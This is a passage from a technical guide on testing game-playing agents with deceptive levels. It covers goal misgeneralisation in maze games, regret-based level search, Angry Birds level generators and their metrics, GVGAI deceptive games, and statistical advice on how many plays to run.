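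They prove two results about training. With ordinary training, which aims for a high average return, an agent can pursue the proxy everywhere and still earn a nearly perfect average return if distinguishing levels are rare enough. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that earns nothing on those levels and plays the rest perfectly loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best average return, it may produce this agent, though the proof doesn't show that it will.

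The other result is about training that minimises worst-case regret. An agent that comes within 0.01 of the lowest possible value also comes within 0.01 of the best return on any mixture of the available levels. An agent that ignored the cheese would have high regret on levels with the cheese away from the corner, so a search for high regret would choose those levels. The guarantee assumes that the agent can see the whole level, that the search finds the worst mixture, and that the rewards are correct even on rare levels. It also covers only levels that the search can choose.

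### How well the search finds distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues knew which levels were distinguishing, so their experiments also show whether searching for high regret finds the levels a tester would want. They mixed a known share of distinguishing levels into the supply of training levels and compared ordinary training to replay and ACCEL, estimating regret both with an exact solver and from the agent's own best result. They then tested every agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

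In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training produced agents that followed the proxy unless at least about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. Every regret-based method produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% were distinguishing, and some methods needed even fewer. The searches had picked distinguishing levels far more often than their share of the available levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also checked that the failing agents did well on ordinary levels and still reached the corner on distinguishing ones. Otherwise, low scores might have meant only that the agents could not navigate the mazes.

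The share needed varies between games. In modified CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough for ordinary training, though they tested no smaller share except zero. In Cheese on a Dish, where the proxy is to reach a dish that usually holds the cheese, 1% was enough. The way a game presents its objects also matters. The agent's input for this game repeated the dish's position six times and gave the cheese's position once. When the researchers gave both once, ordinary training was much less likely to produce agents that chased the dish.

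The exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used the agent's own best result to estimate regret. Most training levels had three keys and ten chests, so picking up every key was usually sensible. The distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests, and an agent that still gathered all the keys wasted time. With so few chests, the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance, so its best result was far below what was possible and the estimated regret was low. ACCEL performed well when it used the exact solver instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's greater freedom to alter levels worsened the problem, because it followed the faulty estimate further than replay did.

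The changes a search can make to a level also limit what it can find. In the main experiments, ACCEL could move walls but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so it could not find any when the supply contained none. When it could move the cheese, it prevented misgeneralisation even without distinguishing levels in the supply. A tester should therefore let the search change as many features as possible, including those that never varied in training, such as the position of the goal.

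For some trained agents, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also made 122 copies of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. They then coloured each square of a map by the agent's return when the cheese was there. Agents that had followed the corner proxy did well only for some positions, and even some of the better agents did poorly at isolated positions. Such a map takes little effort to make once a search has suggested which feature matters, and it gives the tester a matched set of levels instead of a single failure.

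### Search and templates together

Search has an advantage over templates when nobody knows what is wrong with an agent. Probably no one would have written a template for slow-running opponents before watching TiZero fail against one. But a search produces only a level and a low score, without the stated trap and known solution that come with a template. Someone still has to work out which heuristic the agent was following and what in the level made it fail.

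We may also learn little about other agents from a level found by search. MADRID's levels are the ones on which TiZero did badly, and another football agent could fail on different ones. If a tester ran both agents on MADRID's levels, TiZero would look worse simply because the search had selected its failures. A fair comparison would need a separate search for each agent, or levels that the tester chose without looking at either agent's results.

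The two methods work best in sequence. The tester first runs a search with several comparison players, replays the stored levels to remove lucky results, and looks for failures that seem to have a common cause. The tester then states the suspected heuristic and makes new levels by template or by hand, each with a control. In the cheese mazes, for example, a search might return thirty mazes where the mouse runs to the top left corner. The tester would guess that the mouse is ignoring the cheese, draw fifty new mazes, and make two copies of each, one with the cheese in the corner and one with it elsewhere. If the mouse reached the cheese in nearly all the corner copies and few of the others, the guess would have passed a test on levels separate from the ones that suggested it.

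## Checking that a level is solvable, fair and deceptive

A level generator can produce levels that collapse before the first shot, levels that nobody can win, and levels that any careless player can win. A tester should look for these faults before drawing conclusions from an agent's results. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks:

1. Let the level run without input and make sure that nothing falls over.
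2. Replay the intended solution.
3. Search for solutions that avoid the trap.
4. Run the heuristic on the level and on its control level.
5. Ask people to play the level.

### Four measurements of generated Angry Birds levels

Gamage and colleagues measured how often their generator's levels were faulty. They switched off the validation step that normally removes bad levels, then calculated four figures for each type of deception:

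- The stability rate is the share of levels in which nothing moves at the start, out of 100 levels of each type.
- The solvability rate is the share of levels that the generator's own solution solves, out of 50 levels of each type.
- The deceptive score, *D*, is the share of other strategies that fail, averaged over 50 levels of each type.
- The difference from handmade levels, *C*, is the share of handmade levels that an agent solves minus the share of generated levels it solves, averaged over three competition agents. A positive figure means that the generated levels are harder.

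The formulas for the deceptive score and the difference from handmade levels are:

*D* = (1/*N*) Σₙ (1/*T*ₙ) Σₜ (1 − *P*ₙₜ)

*C* = (1/*A*) Σₐ [(1/*M*) Σₘ *P*ₐₘ − (1/*N*) Σₙ *P*ₐₙ]

Here *N* is the number of generated levels, *M* the number of handmade levels, *A* the number of agents and *T*ₙ the number of strategies tried on level *n*. Each *P* is 1 if the strategy or agent solves the level and 0 if not. The table lists the deception types from the lowest solvability rate to the highest.

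| Deception type | Stability rate | Solvability rate | Deceptive score | Difference from handmade levels (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-greedy actions | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 7.56 |
| Rolling or falling objects | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 3.41 |
| Non-fixed tap time | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Entity strength analysis | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.89 | −6.67 |
| TNT | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.95 | −9.26 |
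| Clearing paths | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −1.75 |

Gamage and colleagues write that the generated and handmade TNT levels were equally difficult, but their table shows the zero difference for non-fixed tap time and the largest negative difference for TNT. The reported solvability rates of 0.81, 0.87 and 0.95 are also inconsistent with the stated sample of 50 levels, which can only give multiples of 0.02. All six rates would fit a sample of 100 levels, so the stated sample size may be wrong.

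### Stability and the intended solution

The generator's stability check measures the objects' speeds only after two seconds, so a tower that fell at once and then lay still would pass. The collapse may even kill a pig and solve part of the level. A tester should therefore also compare the objects' positions with where they started. In a grid game, the equivalent check is to let the avatar stand still for a few steps and see whether a monster kills it before an agent could reasonably react.

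If a game has no random events, one successful replay proves the level is solvable. In a game with wandering monsters, a fixed list of moves can fail through bad luck, so the tester needs a small program that follows the intended plan and reacts to what happens. The tester also needs many runs, because even 20 wins out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate of about 86%.

A solvable level may still be unfair if it requires an extremely accurate shot. Xue, Pinto and colleagues (2021), in *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence*, designed 75 Angry Birds templates so that a player who knows what to do can win by aiming at a particular object instead of an exact coordinate. A tester can check how much accuracy a level requires by replaying its solution with small errors in the release angle. If the shot works at 30° but fails at 29.5° and 30.5°, an agent could recognize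 the deception and still lose.

### What the deceptive score measures

Suppose a tester tries ten strategies besides the intended solution, and one of them solves the level. Nine of the ten terms in the formula are 1 and the other is 0, so the level scores 0.9. If all ten fail on a second level, that level scores 1, and the two levels average 0.95.

The same average can describe very different sets of levels. A score of 0.95 over 50 levels and ten strategies means 25 unintended successes in 500 attempts. These could come from half the levels having one unintended solution each, in which case the template needs work. They could also come from just three levels, two solved by all ten strategies and one by five, in which case the tester can discard those three and keep the other 47. Reporting the share of levels on which no unintended solution was found would help distinguish these cases. Khalifa,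 Gallotta and colleagues (2025), in *The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark*, use pass rates of this kind to compare generators. They also measure the share of items that differ enough from one another, which is worth copying because fifty near-identical levels test little more than one level would.

A bigger problem is that an impossible level gets the highest score. If platforms completely enclose the pig, all ten strategies fail and the level scores 1. The score doesn't separate deceptive levels from impossible ones. A search for high scores would collect unsolvable levels, much as a search for low returns does.

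With validation switched off, the published scores probably include some levels like this. The generator's own solution failed on 19% of the non-greedy levels. Suppose that Gamage and colleagues calculated the deceptive score on the same levels, and that every level whose solution failed scored 1. If *x* is the average score of the remaining levels, then:

0.95 = 0.19 × 1 + 0.81 × *x*

This gives *x* ≈ 0.94, so the effect is small. The largest change among the six types is from 0.91 to 0.89, for rolling or falling objects. The true effect may be even smaller, because a level whose intended solution fails can have another solution. The error could be serious with a worse generator. If 60% of its levels were impossible and half the strategies solved each remaining level, the generator would still score 0.8.

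The choice of strategies also favours the generator. Gamage and colleagues tested the finished levels with ten variants of the same four tactics they had used to test the structures. Most of their templates select structures that only one of the tested strategies can clear with the birds provided, so it is not surprising that similar strategies mostly failed. Strategies that were not used to build the levels would give a more convincing score.

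They also didn't calculate the score for any ordinary levels, so nobody knows whether 0.95 is unusually high. Most shots fail on most difficult levels. Xue and colleagues ran four agents on levels from the 2021 Angry Birds competition, which they had not selected for deception. Bambirds solved 27% of them, Eagle's Wing and Datalab 20% each, and Pig Shooter, which only aims at pigs, solved none. If we treat the four agents as four strategies, those levels have a deceptive score of about 0.83.

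### Searching for unintended solutions

In a small game with a limited number of moves, a program can check every solution. Smith, Butler and Popović (2013), in *Quantifying over Play*, did this for Refraction, an educational game about fractions. The player places pieces on a grid to bend, split and combine laser beams until each target receives a beam of the right strength. Smith and colleagues wanted puzzles that players could solve only by practising a given concept, such as splitting a beam. They state the requirement as follows:

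∃ *s*, *p* ∀ *t*: Solves(*s*, *p*) and [Solves(*t*, *p*) ⇒ Concept(*t*, *p*)]

The condition is that a puzzle *p* has a solution *s*, and that every solution *t* to the puzzle uses the concept. To build a deceptive level, a tester can instead require that every solution be one the heuristic would not have suggested. Smith and colleagues mention this as a way to force players to rethink their strategy.

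When Smith and colleagues' program finds a shortcut in a puzzle, it uses that shortcut to rule out other puzzles with the same flaw. The simplest method, generating solvable puzzles and discarding those with shortcuts, could repeat the same flaw many times. On a laptop from 2011, the program took about 7 seconds to make a puzzle that required splitting and combining beams, and 152 seconds to make one in which a single network of beams had to connect every piece.

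In one of their examples, a designer wanted players to add 1/12 and 1/12 to get 2/12. The designer added two beams of strength 1/6 as bait for players who wrongly add the denominators too, and so believe that 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/12. But 1/6 equals 2/12, so a player could solve the puzzle with one of those beams and no addition. The team noticed this only much later. Anyone who adds bait to a level should check whether the bait also helps to solve it.

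No program can try every possible shot in Angry Birds, but random shots are a reasonable substitute. Xue and colleagues ran a random agent 50 times on each of their test tasks. If an unintended solution works in 5% of random plays, the agent has a 92% chance of finding it in 50 plays. If it works in only 1%, the chance falls to about 40%.

The tester also has to decide which solutions count as unintended. The deceptive score counts every successful strategy except the recorded one, so a slightly higher shot that rolls the same ball into the same pig would lower the score, even though an agent that chose it would have understood the level. It is better to classify solutions by what happens in them. In *Playspecs*, Osborn, Samuel and colleagues (2015) let designers write rules about the order of events, such as "the red, green and blue switches must be flipped in that order". They added an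 automatic solver to PuzzleScript, an engine for grid puzzles, that reports solutions which break these rules. For the rolling level, a suitable rule would be that the bird hits the ball before anything hits the pig. For DeceptiCoins, it would be that the player enters the far path. Osborn and colleagues warn that checking every solution takes a lot of computation.

### Comparison with handmade levels

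Gamage and colleagues ran Datalab, Eagle's Wing and Bambirds on both generated and handmade levels to find out whether the two kinds affect agents in the same way. The handmade set was 30 levels by Stephenson and Renz, about five for each type of deception.

With so few handmade levels, the differences in the table are too imprecise to mean much. Three agents playing five levels give 15 results, so one extra win would change the difference by 6.7 percentage points. Every difference in the table is smaller than the change two extra wins would make. Averaging over agents can also hide differences between them. If one agent did 30 points better on the generated levels and another did 30 points worse, the two would cancel out.

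Unsolvable levels may have affected this comparison too. The generated levels were harder than the handmade ones for only two types, non-greedy actions and rolling or falling objects, and these two types also had the lowest solvability rates. This may be a coincidence, but the tester could check by running the agents only on levels that have passed validation.

Even if agents' results on the generated levels perfectly matched their results on the handmade ones, that would not prove the generated levels are deceptive, since agents may fail on both only because both are difficult.

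### Measuring the effect of the trap

By definition, a level is deceptive only if the heuristic succeeds on comparable ordinary levels. A direct measure is the heuristic's success rate on control levels minus its success rate on the matching deceptive levels. The tester should calculate this difference using a simple program that only follows the heuristic, such as Pig Shooter for the rule "always aim at a pig", so that the result depends only on the levels and the heuristic.

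Suppose a tester has two sets of 50 pairs, each consisting of a deceptive level and its control. The heuristic plays every level once.

| Result for the pair | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Wins on both levels | 10 | 8 |
| Wins only on the control level | 35 | 4 |
| Wins only on the deceptive level | 0 | 2 |
| Loses on both levels | 5 | 36 |
| Success rate on control levels | 90% | 24% |
| Success rate on deceptive levels | 20% | 20% |
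| Difference | 70 points | 4 points |
| Approximate 95% interval | 57 to 83 points | −6 to 14 points |

The heuristic fails on 80% of the deceptive levels in each set, so a score based only on failures would rate the sets equally. But the trap causes most of the failures in set A, while the levels in set B are mostly hard for other reasons. If *b* is the number of pairs won only on the control level, *c* the number won only on the deceptive level and *n* the number of pairs, the standard error of the difference in win rate is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. For set A this is 6.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference.

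A good control level can be difficult to make, because removing the deceptive feature may also remove the solution. *NovPhy* (2023) deals with a similar problem in a set of Angry Birds tasks with unfamiliar features, such as reversed gravity or a fan that blows objects sideways. Its designers made 40 templates with such a feature and a normal counterpart for each. To make the counterpart, they removed the feature and then adjusted the layout so the task could be solved without it. They also made sure that the two tasks needed different solutions.

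Because of those layout adjustments, the tasks in a pair differ in more than the unfamiliar feature. For a deceptive level, the tester can avoid this by swapping the order of two birds or the positions of two piles of coins. If the tester has to make a further change, such as moving a platform, they can add a third version of the level that keeps the trap but includes the moved platform. If the heuristic still fails there, moving the platform is probably not what made the control level easier.

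### Testing levels on people

Replaying a solution proves that one exists, but not that a player could find it from what is visible on the screen. Having people play the level can provide evidence that they could, as long as the tester separates failures caused by poor aim from those caused by choosing the wrong plan.

In a student project with the same title as Stephenson and Renz's paper, Tang Pak Hei (2021/22) gave nine handmade levels to both people and agents. There were three levels for each of three ideas:

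- In the "rebounding birds" levels, the player has to bounce a bird off a wall to reach the pig. All five agents failed. People did well on the first two levels, but four players failed the third, one of them experienced, and Tang judged it too hard.
- In the "separated TNT" levels, the TNT is nowhere near the pig and serves only as a distraction. Most of the agents ignored it and won, so the levels did not deceive them. Every human player ignored it too, although two missed the pig on the third level.
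- In the "destroying building" levels, the player has to knock down the structure under the pig. Almost all the agents failed, and every human player succeeded.

The third group comes closest to what a tester wants. The agents also failed in the expected way, by shooting straight at the pig and hitting the platforms in front of it. The two players who missed in the TNT levels had chosen the right target, so the pass rate alone would have understated how well they understood the level.

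Xue and colleagues reduced the effect of poor aim by showing players the path the bird would take. Their volunteers, who were not experienced at Angry Birds, had up to five attempts at each task. They solved almost all the tasks, in 1.86 attempts on average, after thinking for about 24 seconds per task. The non-greedy tasks took the most attempts and the second-longest thinking time.

People evidently fall for traps too. Players were least likely to pass within five attempts on tasks about the relative weight of objects, although they spent only an average amount of time thinking about them. Xue and colleagues suggest that some players acted on the first strategy that came to mind, which was wrong. A fairness check therefore shouldn't require people to succeed at the first attempt. One could explain the intended solution to players who fail and let them try again. If they then succeed, the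 level was deceptive but fair. If they still fail, it probably demands too much precision.

Comparing people's results with agents' requires care because Xue and colleagues scored them differently. A human player who passed at the first attempt received 100%, and one who passed at the fifth received 20%. For the competition agents, they averaged the results of five attempts. With a one-in-five chance of winning each attempt, an agent would average 20% and a person about 46%, assuming that the person's score falls in equal steps from the first attempt to the fifth.

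A level can also be fair to people but unfair to agents. In one group of *NovPhy* tasks, the slingshot is on the right of the level instead of the left. Human players passed 97% of the last two tasks in each sequence, while all eleven agents had a pass rate of zero. The agents may have failed to adapt, but some may have had no practical way to aim left, because *NovPhy*'s aiming tool calculates shots for the normal game. A tester can check for this by replaying the intended solution with only the actions and tools available to the agent.

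### Choosing levels that separate agents

After these checks, the tester may have more levels than there is time to run. *A Continuous Information Gain Measure to Find the Most Discriminatory Problems* (Stephenson, Levine and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to choose a small set that reveals the most about how agents differ. The method measures how much information a result gives about which agent produced it.

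Suppose two of four agents always win a level and the other two always lose. An unknown agent's result then halves the number of agents it could be, which is one bit of information. Identifying the agent takes two bits. A second level adds the missing bit if it separates the members of each pair, but adds nothing if it divides the agents into the same pairs. A level that all four lose gives no information. Measuring information therefore has an advantage over the deceptive score, which gives such a level the highest possible value.

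Real results vary from run to run, so Stephenson and colleagues model each agent's performance on a game as a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ. They first calculate how well agent *b* would explain the average result of agent *a*:

*f*(*a*, *b*) = exp[−(μₐ − μ_b)² / 2(σₐ + σ_b)²] / [√(2π) (σₐ + σ_b)]

Dividing *f*(*a*, *b*) by the sum of *f*(*a*, *c*) over all agents *c* gives a probability, *p*(*b*|*a*). For a set of |*A*| equally likely agents, the information gain is then:

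log₂|*A*| − (1/|*A*|) Σₐ Σ_b −*p*(*b*|*a*) log₂ *p*(*b*|*a*)

The first term is the uncertainty before seeing a result, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The measure barely distinguishes two agents that win 49% and 50% of the time, but it almost completely separates two that win 10% and 90% of the time with little noise.

Stephenson and colleagues applied the measure to 27 planning agents and 108 GVGAI games, including six of Anderson and colleagues' deceptive games, using nearly four million plays, or about 1,369 for each combination of agent and game. They first picked the game with the highest information gain from scores and wins together, then repeatedly added the game that contributed the most new information. The first choice, Freeway, gave 1.89 bits. Adding Invest raised the total to 3.08, and ten games gave 4.68 of the 4.75 bits needed to identify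 an agent exactly. Intersection had the third-highest information gain on its own but was not among the ten, probably because it resembles Freeway.

SisterSaviour was the fifth game chosen, so two of the six deceptive games made the top ten. If the ten had been chosen at random, the chance of including at least two deceptive games would have been about one in ten, so this is weak evidence that deceptive games are especially good at separating agents. It also matters whether agents are compared by wins or by scores. Every agent eventually loses Invest, so wins and losses don't distinguish the agents, but its scores separate them better than those of any other game.

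Information gain works for individual levels as well as whole games, but it depends on which agents the tester includes. If they all use the same heuristic, they will all fail on a level that exploits it, and the information gain will be zero even though the tester needs such levels. Including a program that plays the intended solution avoids this. The tester should also keep some levels regardless of their information gain, because a future agent may be the first to solve them.

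## Running the test on planning and trained agents

Most published tests on deceptive levels date from 2018 to 2021, so their results describe the agents of those years. Researchers ran planning agents and trained agents on the arcade games, and ran competition entries on the Angry Birds levels. A few newer agents have played the same arcade games, but the results don't always show whether they avoided the traps.

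### Thirty-six planners on eleven levels

Anderson and colleagues collected 36 planning agents from the GVGAI competitions and ran each one ten times on each of eleven levels, for 3,960 plays in all. They counted a play as a pass if it followed the level's rational path, which they had defined in advance. The table lists the levels from hardest to easiest.

| Level | Passes in 360 plays | Agents with at least one pass | Agents that passed all ten times |
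|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiZelda 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| DeceptiZelda 2 | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| SisterSaviour | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| WaferThinMints 2 (with exit) | 48 | 8 | 4 |
| DeceptiCoins 2 | 79 | 26 | 0 |
| DeceptiCoins 1 | 116 | 20 | 7 |
| Invest | 124 | 18 | 10 |
| Flower | 133 | 22 | 7 |
| DeceptiCoins 3 | 138 | 19 | 8 |
| Butterflies | 158 | 32 | 2 |
| WaferThinMints 1 (no exit) | 235 | 26 | 21 |

The agents passed 27% of plays overall, and none passed every level. The three hardest levels require the player to turn down an easy reward and deal with dangerous enemies, so an agent could fail them for either reason.

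The two WaferThinMints levels come closest to a deceptive level paired with a control. On the level without an exit, 21 agents ate exactly nine mints in all ten plays. Fifteen of those 21 never ate exactly nine on the level with an exit. They had already shown they could stop at nine, so the exit must have drawn them away from the remaining mints.

Three agents that did reasonably well elsewhere (bladerunner, AtheneAI and SJA86) passed only once in 30 plays on the level without an exit. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these agents build their own simplified model of the game and rely on it when they should check the simulator. This may be true of bladerunner, which also failed ten further plays. But SJA86 passed seven of its next ten, so a model that always treats mints as good can't explain its results.

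### Rankings that reverse

IceLab, an agent that combines several search methods, came first overall, passing eight of the eleven levels. On Butterflies, it passed only 2 times in 10, while plain greedy search, which came 33rd, passed 9 times in 10. Anderson and colleagues use this comparison to show that no agent is best at everything.

Their follow-up undermines the example. They ran 25 of the agents another ten times on each level, and over all twenty plays of Butterflies, IceLab passed 9 times and greedy search 10. Greedy search therefore went from nine passes in the first ten plays to one in the next ten. An unchanged agent would show a swing that large about one time in a thousand, so perhaps something in the set-up had changed. On Invest, IceLab has ten passes after ten plays but only two after twenty, which is impossible if the second count includes the first.

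Other reversals held up over twenty plays:

| Agent | WaferThinMints 2 | Flower | DeceptiCoins 1 | DeceptiCoins 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YBCriber | 20 | 0 | 20 | 9 |
| aStar | 0 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| IceLab | 20 | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| CatLinux | 0 | 15 | 0 | 10 |

YBCriber always passed the second mint level and never passed Flower, while aStar, a standard path-search algorithm, did the opposite. CatLinux never took the better path on the first DeceptiCoins level but did better than the other three agents on the second, where piranhas chase the player. A tester who used only one of these levels would have drawn the wrong conclusion about at least one agent.

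The overall ranking also depends on how one counts passes. Anderson and colleagues ranked agents by the number of levels they passed at least once, and broke ties by the number they passed in all ten plays. By that rule, MH2015 came third with only 31 passes in 110 plays, and YBCriber came eighth with 55. If agents were ranked by total passes, IceLab would still be first, but YBCriber would share second place and MH2015 would drop to 19th.

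Anderson and colleagues see the ranking as support for their view that sophisticated agents are easier to deceive, since some regular competition leaders lost places. It offers only weak support, because five of the six agents they name as usually finishing in the top five were still in the top nine here. Four of the last five places went to basic methods such as depth-first search, which follows one line of play to its end before trying another.

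They also compared families of algorithms and found that genetic algorithms did better than most on DeceptiZelda. Two of the five genetic algorithms, MH2015 and CatLinux, account for all of the family's passes, so the result reflects those two programs more than genetic algorithms in general.

### Trained agents against planners

Bontrager and colleagues tested agents trained with advantage actor-critic (A2C), in which one part of a neural network chooses actions and another predicts how much reward will follow. When the reward is better than predicted, the network becomes more likely to repeat the action. The agents received only the screen's pixels as input. For each level, the researchers trained five agents from different random starting points, for five million frames each. In pilot runs of twenty million frames, scores had normally settled within two million.

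Six planning agents played the same levels with the usual 40 milliseconds per move. The table gives average scores over about 150 plays.

| Level | A2C | aStar | greedySearch | sampleMCTS | NovelTS | Return42 | YBCriber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins 1 | 5.0 | 3.36 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| DeceptiCoins 2 | 3.79 | 3.54 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| DeceptiCoins 3 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.99 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
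| Invest | 69.6 | 17.53 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 190.12 | 10.91 |
| Flower | 228.86 | 604.99 | 6.83 | 392.73 | 298.51 | 329.73 | 300.73 |
| WaferThinMints | −6.21 | 1.92 | −5.15 | 5.73 | 8.75 | −2.66 | 5.2 |

Larger maps made DeceptiCoins harder for the trained agents. They quickly learned to take the better path on the first level, needed several times longer on the second, and settled on the near path on the third. Recordings of the third level show agents moving back and forth between the two paths at the start. They seem to have learned that coins are worth collecting, but not that the first coin would shut them in.

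On WaferThinMints, the trained agents had the lowest score. A player who survives can't score below zero, and one who dies after nine mints ends on about −11, so their average of −6.21 means they died in more than half their plays. The agents ran to the room with the first mints, ate them, and mostly stayed there, avoiding other mints until the waiter trapped them. Bontrager and colleagues could not tell whether the agents were reading the bar that shows how full the player is or judging the danger from the number of mints lying around. The agents were still learning this level after five million frames, so too little training may partly explain the low score.

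### Getting worse by getting faster

The trained agents' scores on Flower rose at first and then fell sharply. In the recordings, Bontrager and colleagues saw the agents learn a circuit through all the flowers and then run it too fast for the flowers to grow. The agents could not easily return to a slower pace, because slowing down meant passing up a small reward at every flower before any larger one appeared.

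Testing only the finished agents would have shown a middling score of about 229, but not that earlier versions had done better. A tester who trains agents should therefore save copies at intervals and run each one on the level.

The planners' scores are harder to interpret. In the 2018 experiment, where Flower had a single seed and the passing score was 30, YBCriber failed all twenty plays. In 2019, with several seeds, it averaged about 301. It may not have waited any longer before picking, since several plants yield more points than one even when picked early. A passing score therefore has to be reset whenever the level changes.

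### Waiting in the corner

Invest produced the oddest behaviour. Before training, the agents wandered into all three bankers by accident and scored fairly well. As they learned to avoid the immediate loss of points, they stopped investing with the blue banker, then the red, then the green, and their scores dropped. Later they returned to the green banker, which had the shortest delay, and used only that banker.

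All five agents waited out the delay in a far corner, some at the top and others at the bottom. The walk took about as long as the green banker's delay, so the agent reached the corner about when the points arrived. Bontrager and colleagues call this a superstition and compare it to pigeons that developed odd movements when a machine fed them at regular times. Waiting beside the banker would have let the agents make more investments.

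The agents may also have used the walk to the corner to measure time. An agent with little or no memory of earlier screens can't count ticks, but its position on the way to the corner shows how much time has passed. Bontrager and colleagues suggest something similar when they say that a larger board might have let the agents learn the other bankers. A tester could check this by changing the green banker's delay to 45 ticks and retraining. If the agents then chose a spot about 45 steps away, they would be using distance to measure time.

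Refusing the blue banker may not have been a mistake. Trained agents usually value later rewards slightly less than immediate ones. With a common setting, each tick of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, so blue's 10 points after 90 ticks are worth about 4 points at the time of investing, less than the 5 points invested. Green returns the equivalent of 3.7 points for 3 invested, and red about 8.2 for 7. An agent trained with that setting would be right to refuse blue, regardless of the final score. Before concluding that an agent fell for a trap, a tester should check whether the intended solution is also the best one under the agent's own settings.

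### The Angry Birds agents

Stephenson and Renz ran the leading Angry Birds agents of the time on their handmade levels, and no agent handled all six categories. They suggest that most agents plan only one shot at a time because the exact outcome of a shot is hard to predict.

Gamage and colleagues later ran three agents (Datalab, Eagle's Wing and Bambirds) on these 30 handmade levels and on 300 generated ones. *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (Stephenson, Renz and colleagues, 2018) describes the competition the agents came from, in which they must solve levels they have not seen before within a time limit. Gamage and colleagues report that categories with high solve rates among the handmade levels tended to have high solve rates among the generated ones too. They show each agent's rates only in a chart and give numbers only for the differences averaged over the three agents. A small average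 difference doesn't show whether the agents solved almost all the levels or almost none.

The larger set of levels mainly makes solve-rate estimates more precise. If an agent solves one of five handmade levels, the 95% confidence interval for its solve rate runs from about 4% to 62%. If it solves ten of fifty generated levels, the interval is about 11% to 33%. Future testers should publish the number of levels solved and attempted for each agent and category.

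The competition's organisers said in the blog post *Angry AI Birds* (2022) that agents had not changed much by the end of that year. Most still only looked for a good shot with the current bird, and none came close to good human players. No agent based on deep learning had reached the semi-finals.

### Later agents on the same arcade games

Some planners have since done much better on two of the traps. *Ensemble Decision Systems for General Video Game Playing* (Anderson, Rodgers and colleagues, 2019) combined several planners in one agent. Each planner has its own aim and suggests a move with a value, and the agent usually plays the highest-valued move. One combination used two copies of OLETS, a strong tree-search planner, with one trying to win and score points and the other trying to visit new parts of the level.

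In 150 plays of SisterSaviour, this pair won 59 times, while OLETS alone won once. Winning requires rescuing all three hostages, so these wins show that the agent gave up the extra points for killing them. On Invest, the ordinary planners averaged five points or less, while a combination of four planners averaged 123. In Lemmings, the player loses points for every wall removed but must remove walls to win. Five of the combinations won at least a few times, and none of the ordinary planners did.

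The second aim also hurt performance. In Plaque Attack, an ordinary game, OLETS won 96% of its plays and the pair won only 30%. Across all 28 games, OLETS won slightly more often, 55.7% against 53.6%. An agent can therefore escape particular traps without getting better at games in general.

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also tested a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, on these games. The model received each game's rules in English and a map made of text characters, and chose one move at a time without a forward model or a record of its earlier moves. It won 100% of its plays of DeceptiZelda and Flower, 80% of Butterflies, 60% of DeceptiCoins and 50% of SisterSaviour, compared with about 10% across all 118 games.

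These figures do not show that GPT-4o-mini avoided the traps. Both exits in DeceptiZelda count as a win, as do both paths in DeceptiCoins, so an agent could fall for the trap every time and still win every time. Li and colleagues ran each level only twice and did not count how often the agent took the rational path. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, and they tested newer models, such as Gemini 3 Flash, only on six ordinary games, where the best of them matched or beat the strongest planner on four. How those models would perform on the deceptive games is still unknown.

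### How many plays to run

Ten plays are too few to compare two agents unless one nearly always passes and the other nearly always fails. If an agent passes half its plays, the 95% confidence interval for its pass rate is about 24% to 76% after ten plays, 30% to 70% after twenty, and 42% to 58% after 150. A tester needs about 40 plays per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 20% and a 50% pass rate.

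The problem gets worse with many comparisons. Li and colleagues ran their newer models five times per level and made 697 pairwise comparisons. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant differences, even where one model won all five plays and the other won none. Pooling the 25 plays from a game's five levels gave clearer results.

If neither the agent nor the level behaves randomly, every play of that level gives the same result, so it is better to run the agent once on each of many generated levels. For trained agents, the number of training runs also matters. Bontrager and colleagues measured their agents' scores quite precisely with 150 plays, but those plays came from only five training runs per level, and an agent from a sixth run might have learned something different.

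A tester should also report plays that ended in a crash or a disqualification. Anderson and colleagues replaced disqualified plays until each agent had ten valid ones. This keeps the number of valid plays equal across agents, but hides how often an agent took too long over a move.

### How much time to allow

An agent can simulate more in forty milliseconds on a fast computer than on a slow one. Anderson and colleagues used a desktop computer; Anderson, Rodgers and colleagues used a laptop with a newer processor; and Stephenson and colleagues used a cluster of 243 processor cores. The same agent may therefore have searched to different depths in the three studies. Limiting calls to the forward model instead of time would remove this difference.

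It also helps to run each agent with several time limits, such as the normal limit, ten times that and a hundred times that. An agent that passes with more time was probably short of computation. If it still fails with a hundred times the normal limit, the problem is more likely how it evaluates what it finds.

Combined planners may also have to divide the time. Two planners sharing 40 milliseconds had about 19 each. Another version gave each planner the full 40 milliseconds and stood still until both had finished. It won Lemmings 43 times in 150 plays, compared with 12 for the version that split the time. But in Chopper, an ordinary game, it won only 16% of plays, compared with 76% for the other version.

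Language models need far more time. Li and colleagues measured about 2.4 seconds per move for GPT-4o-mini and 166 seconds for a DeepSeek reasoning model. At that speed, one 1,500-tick game of Invest would take the DeepSeek model almost three days, so running many plays is impractical.

### Whether to count wins or points

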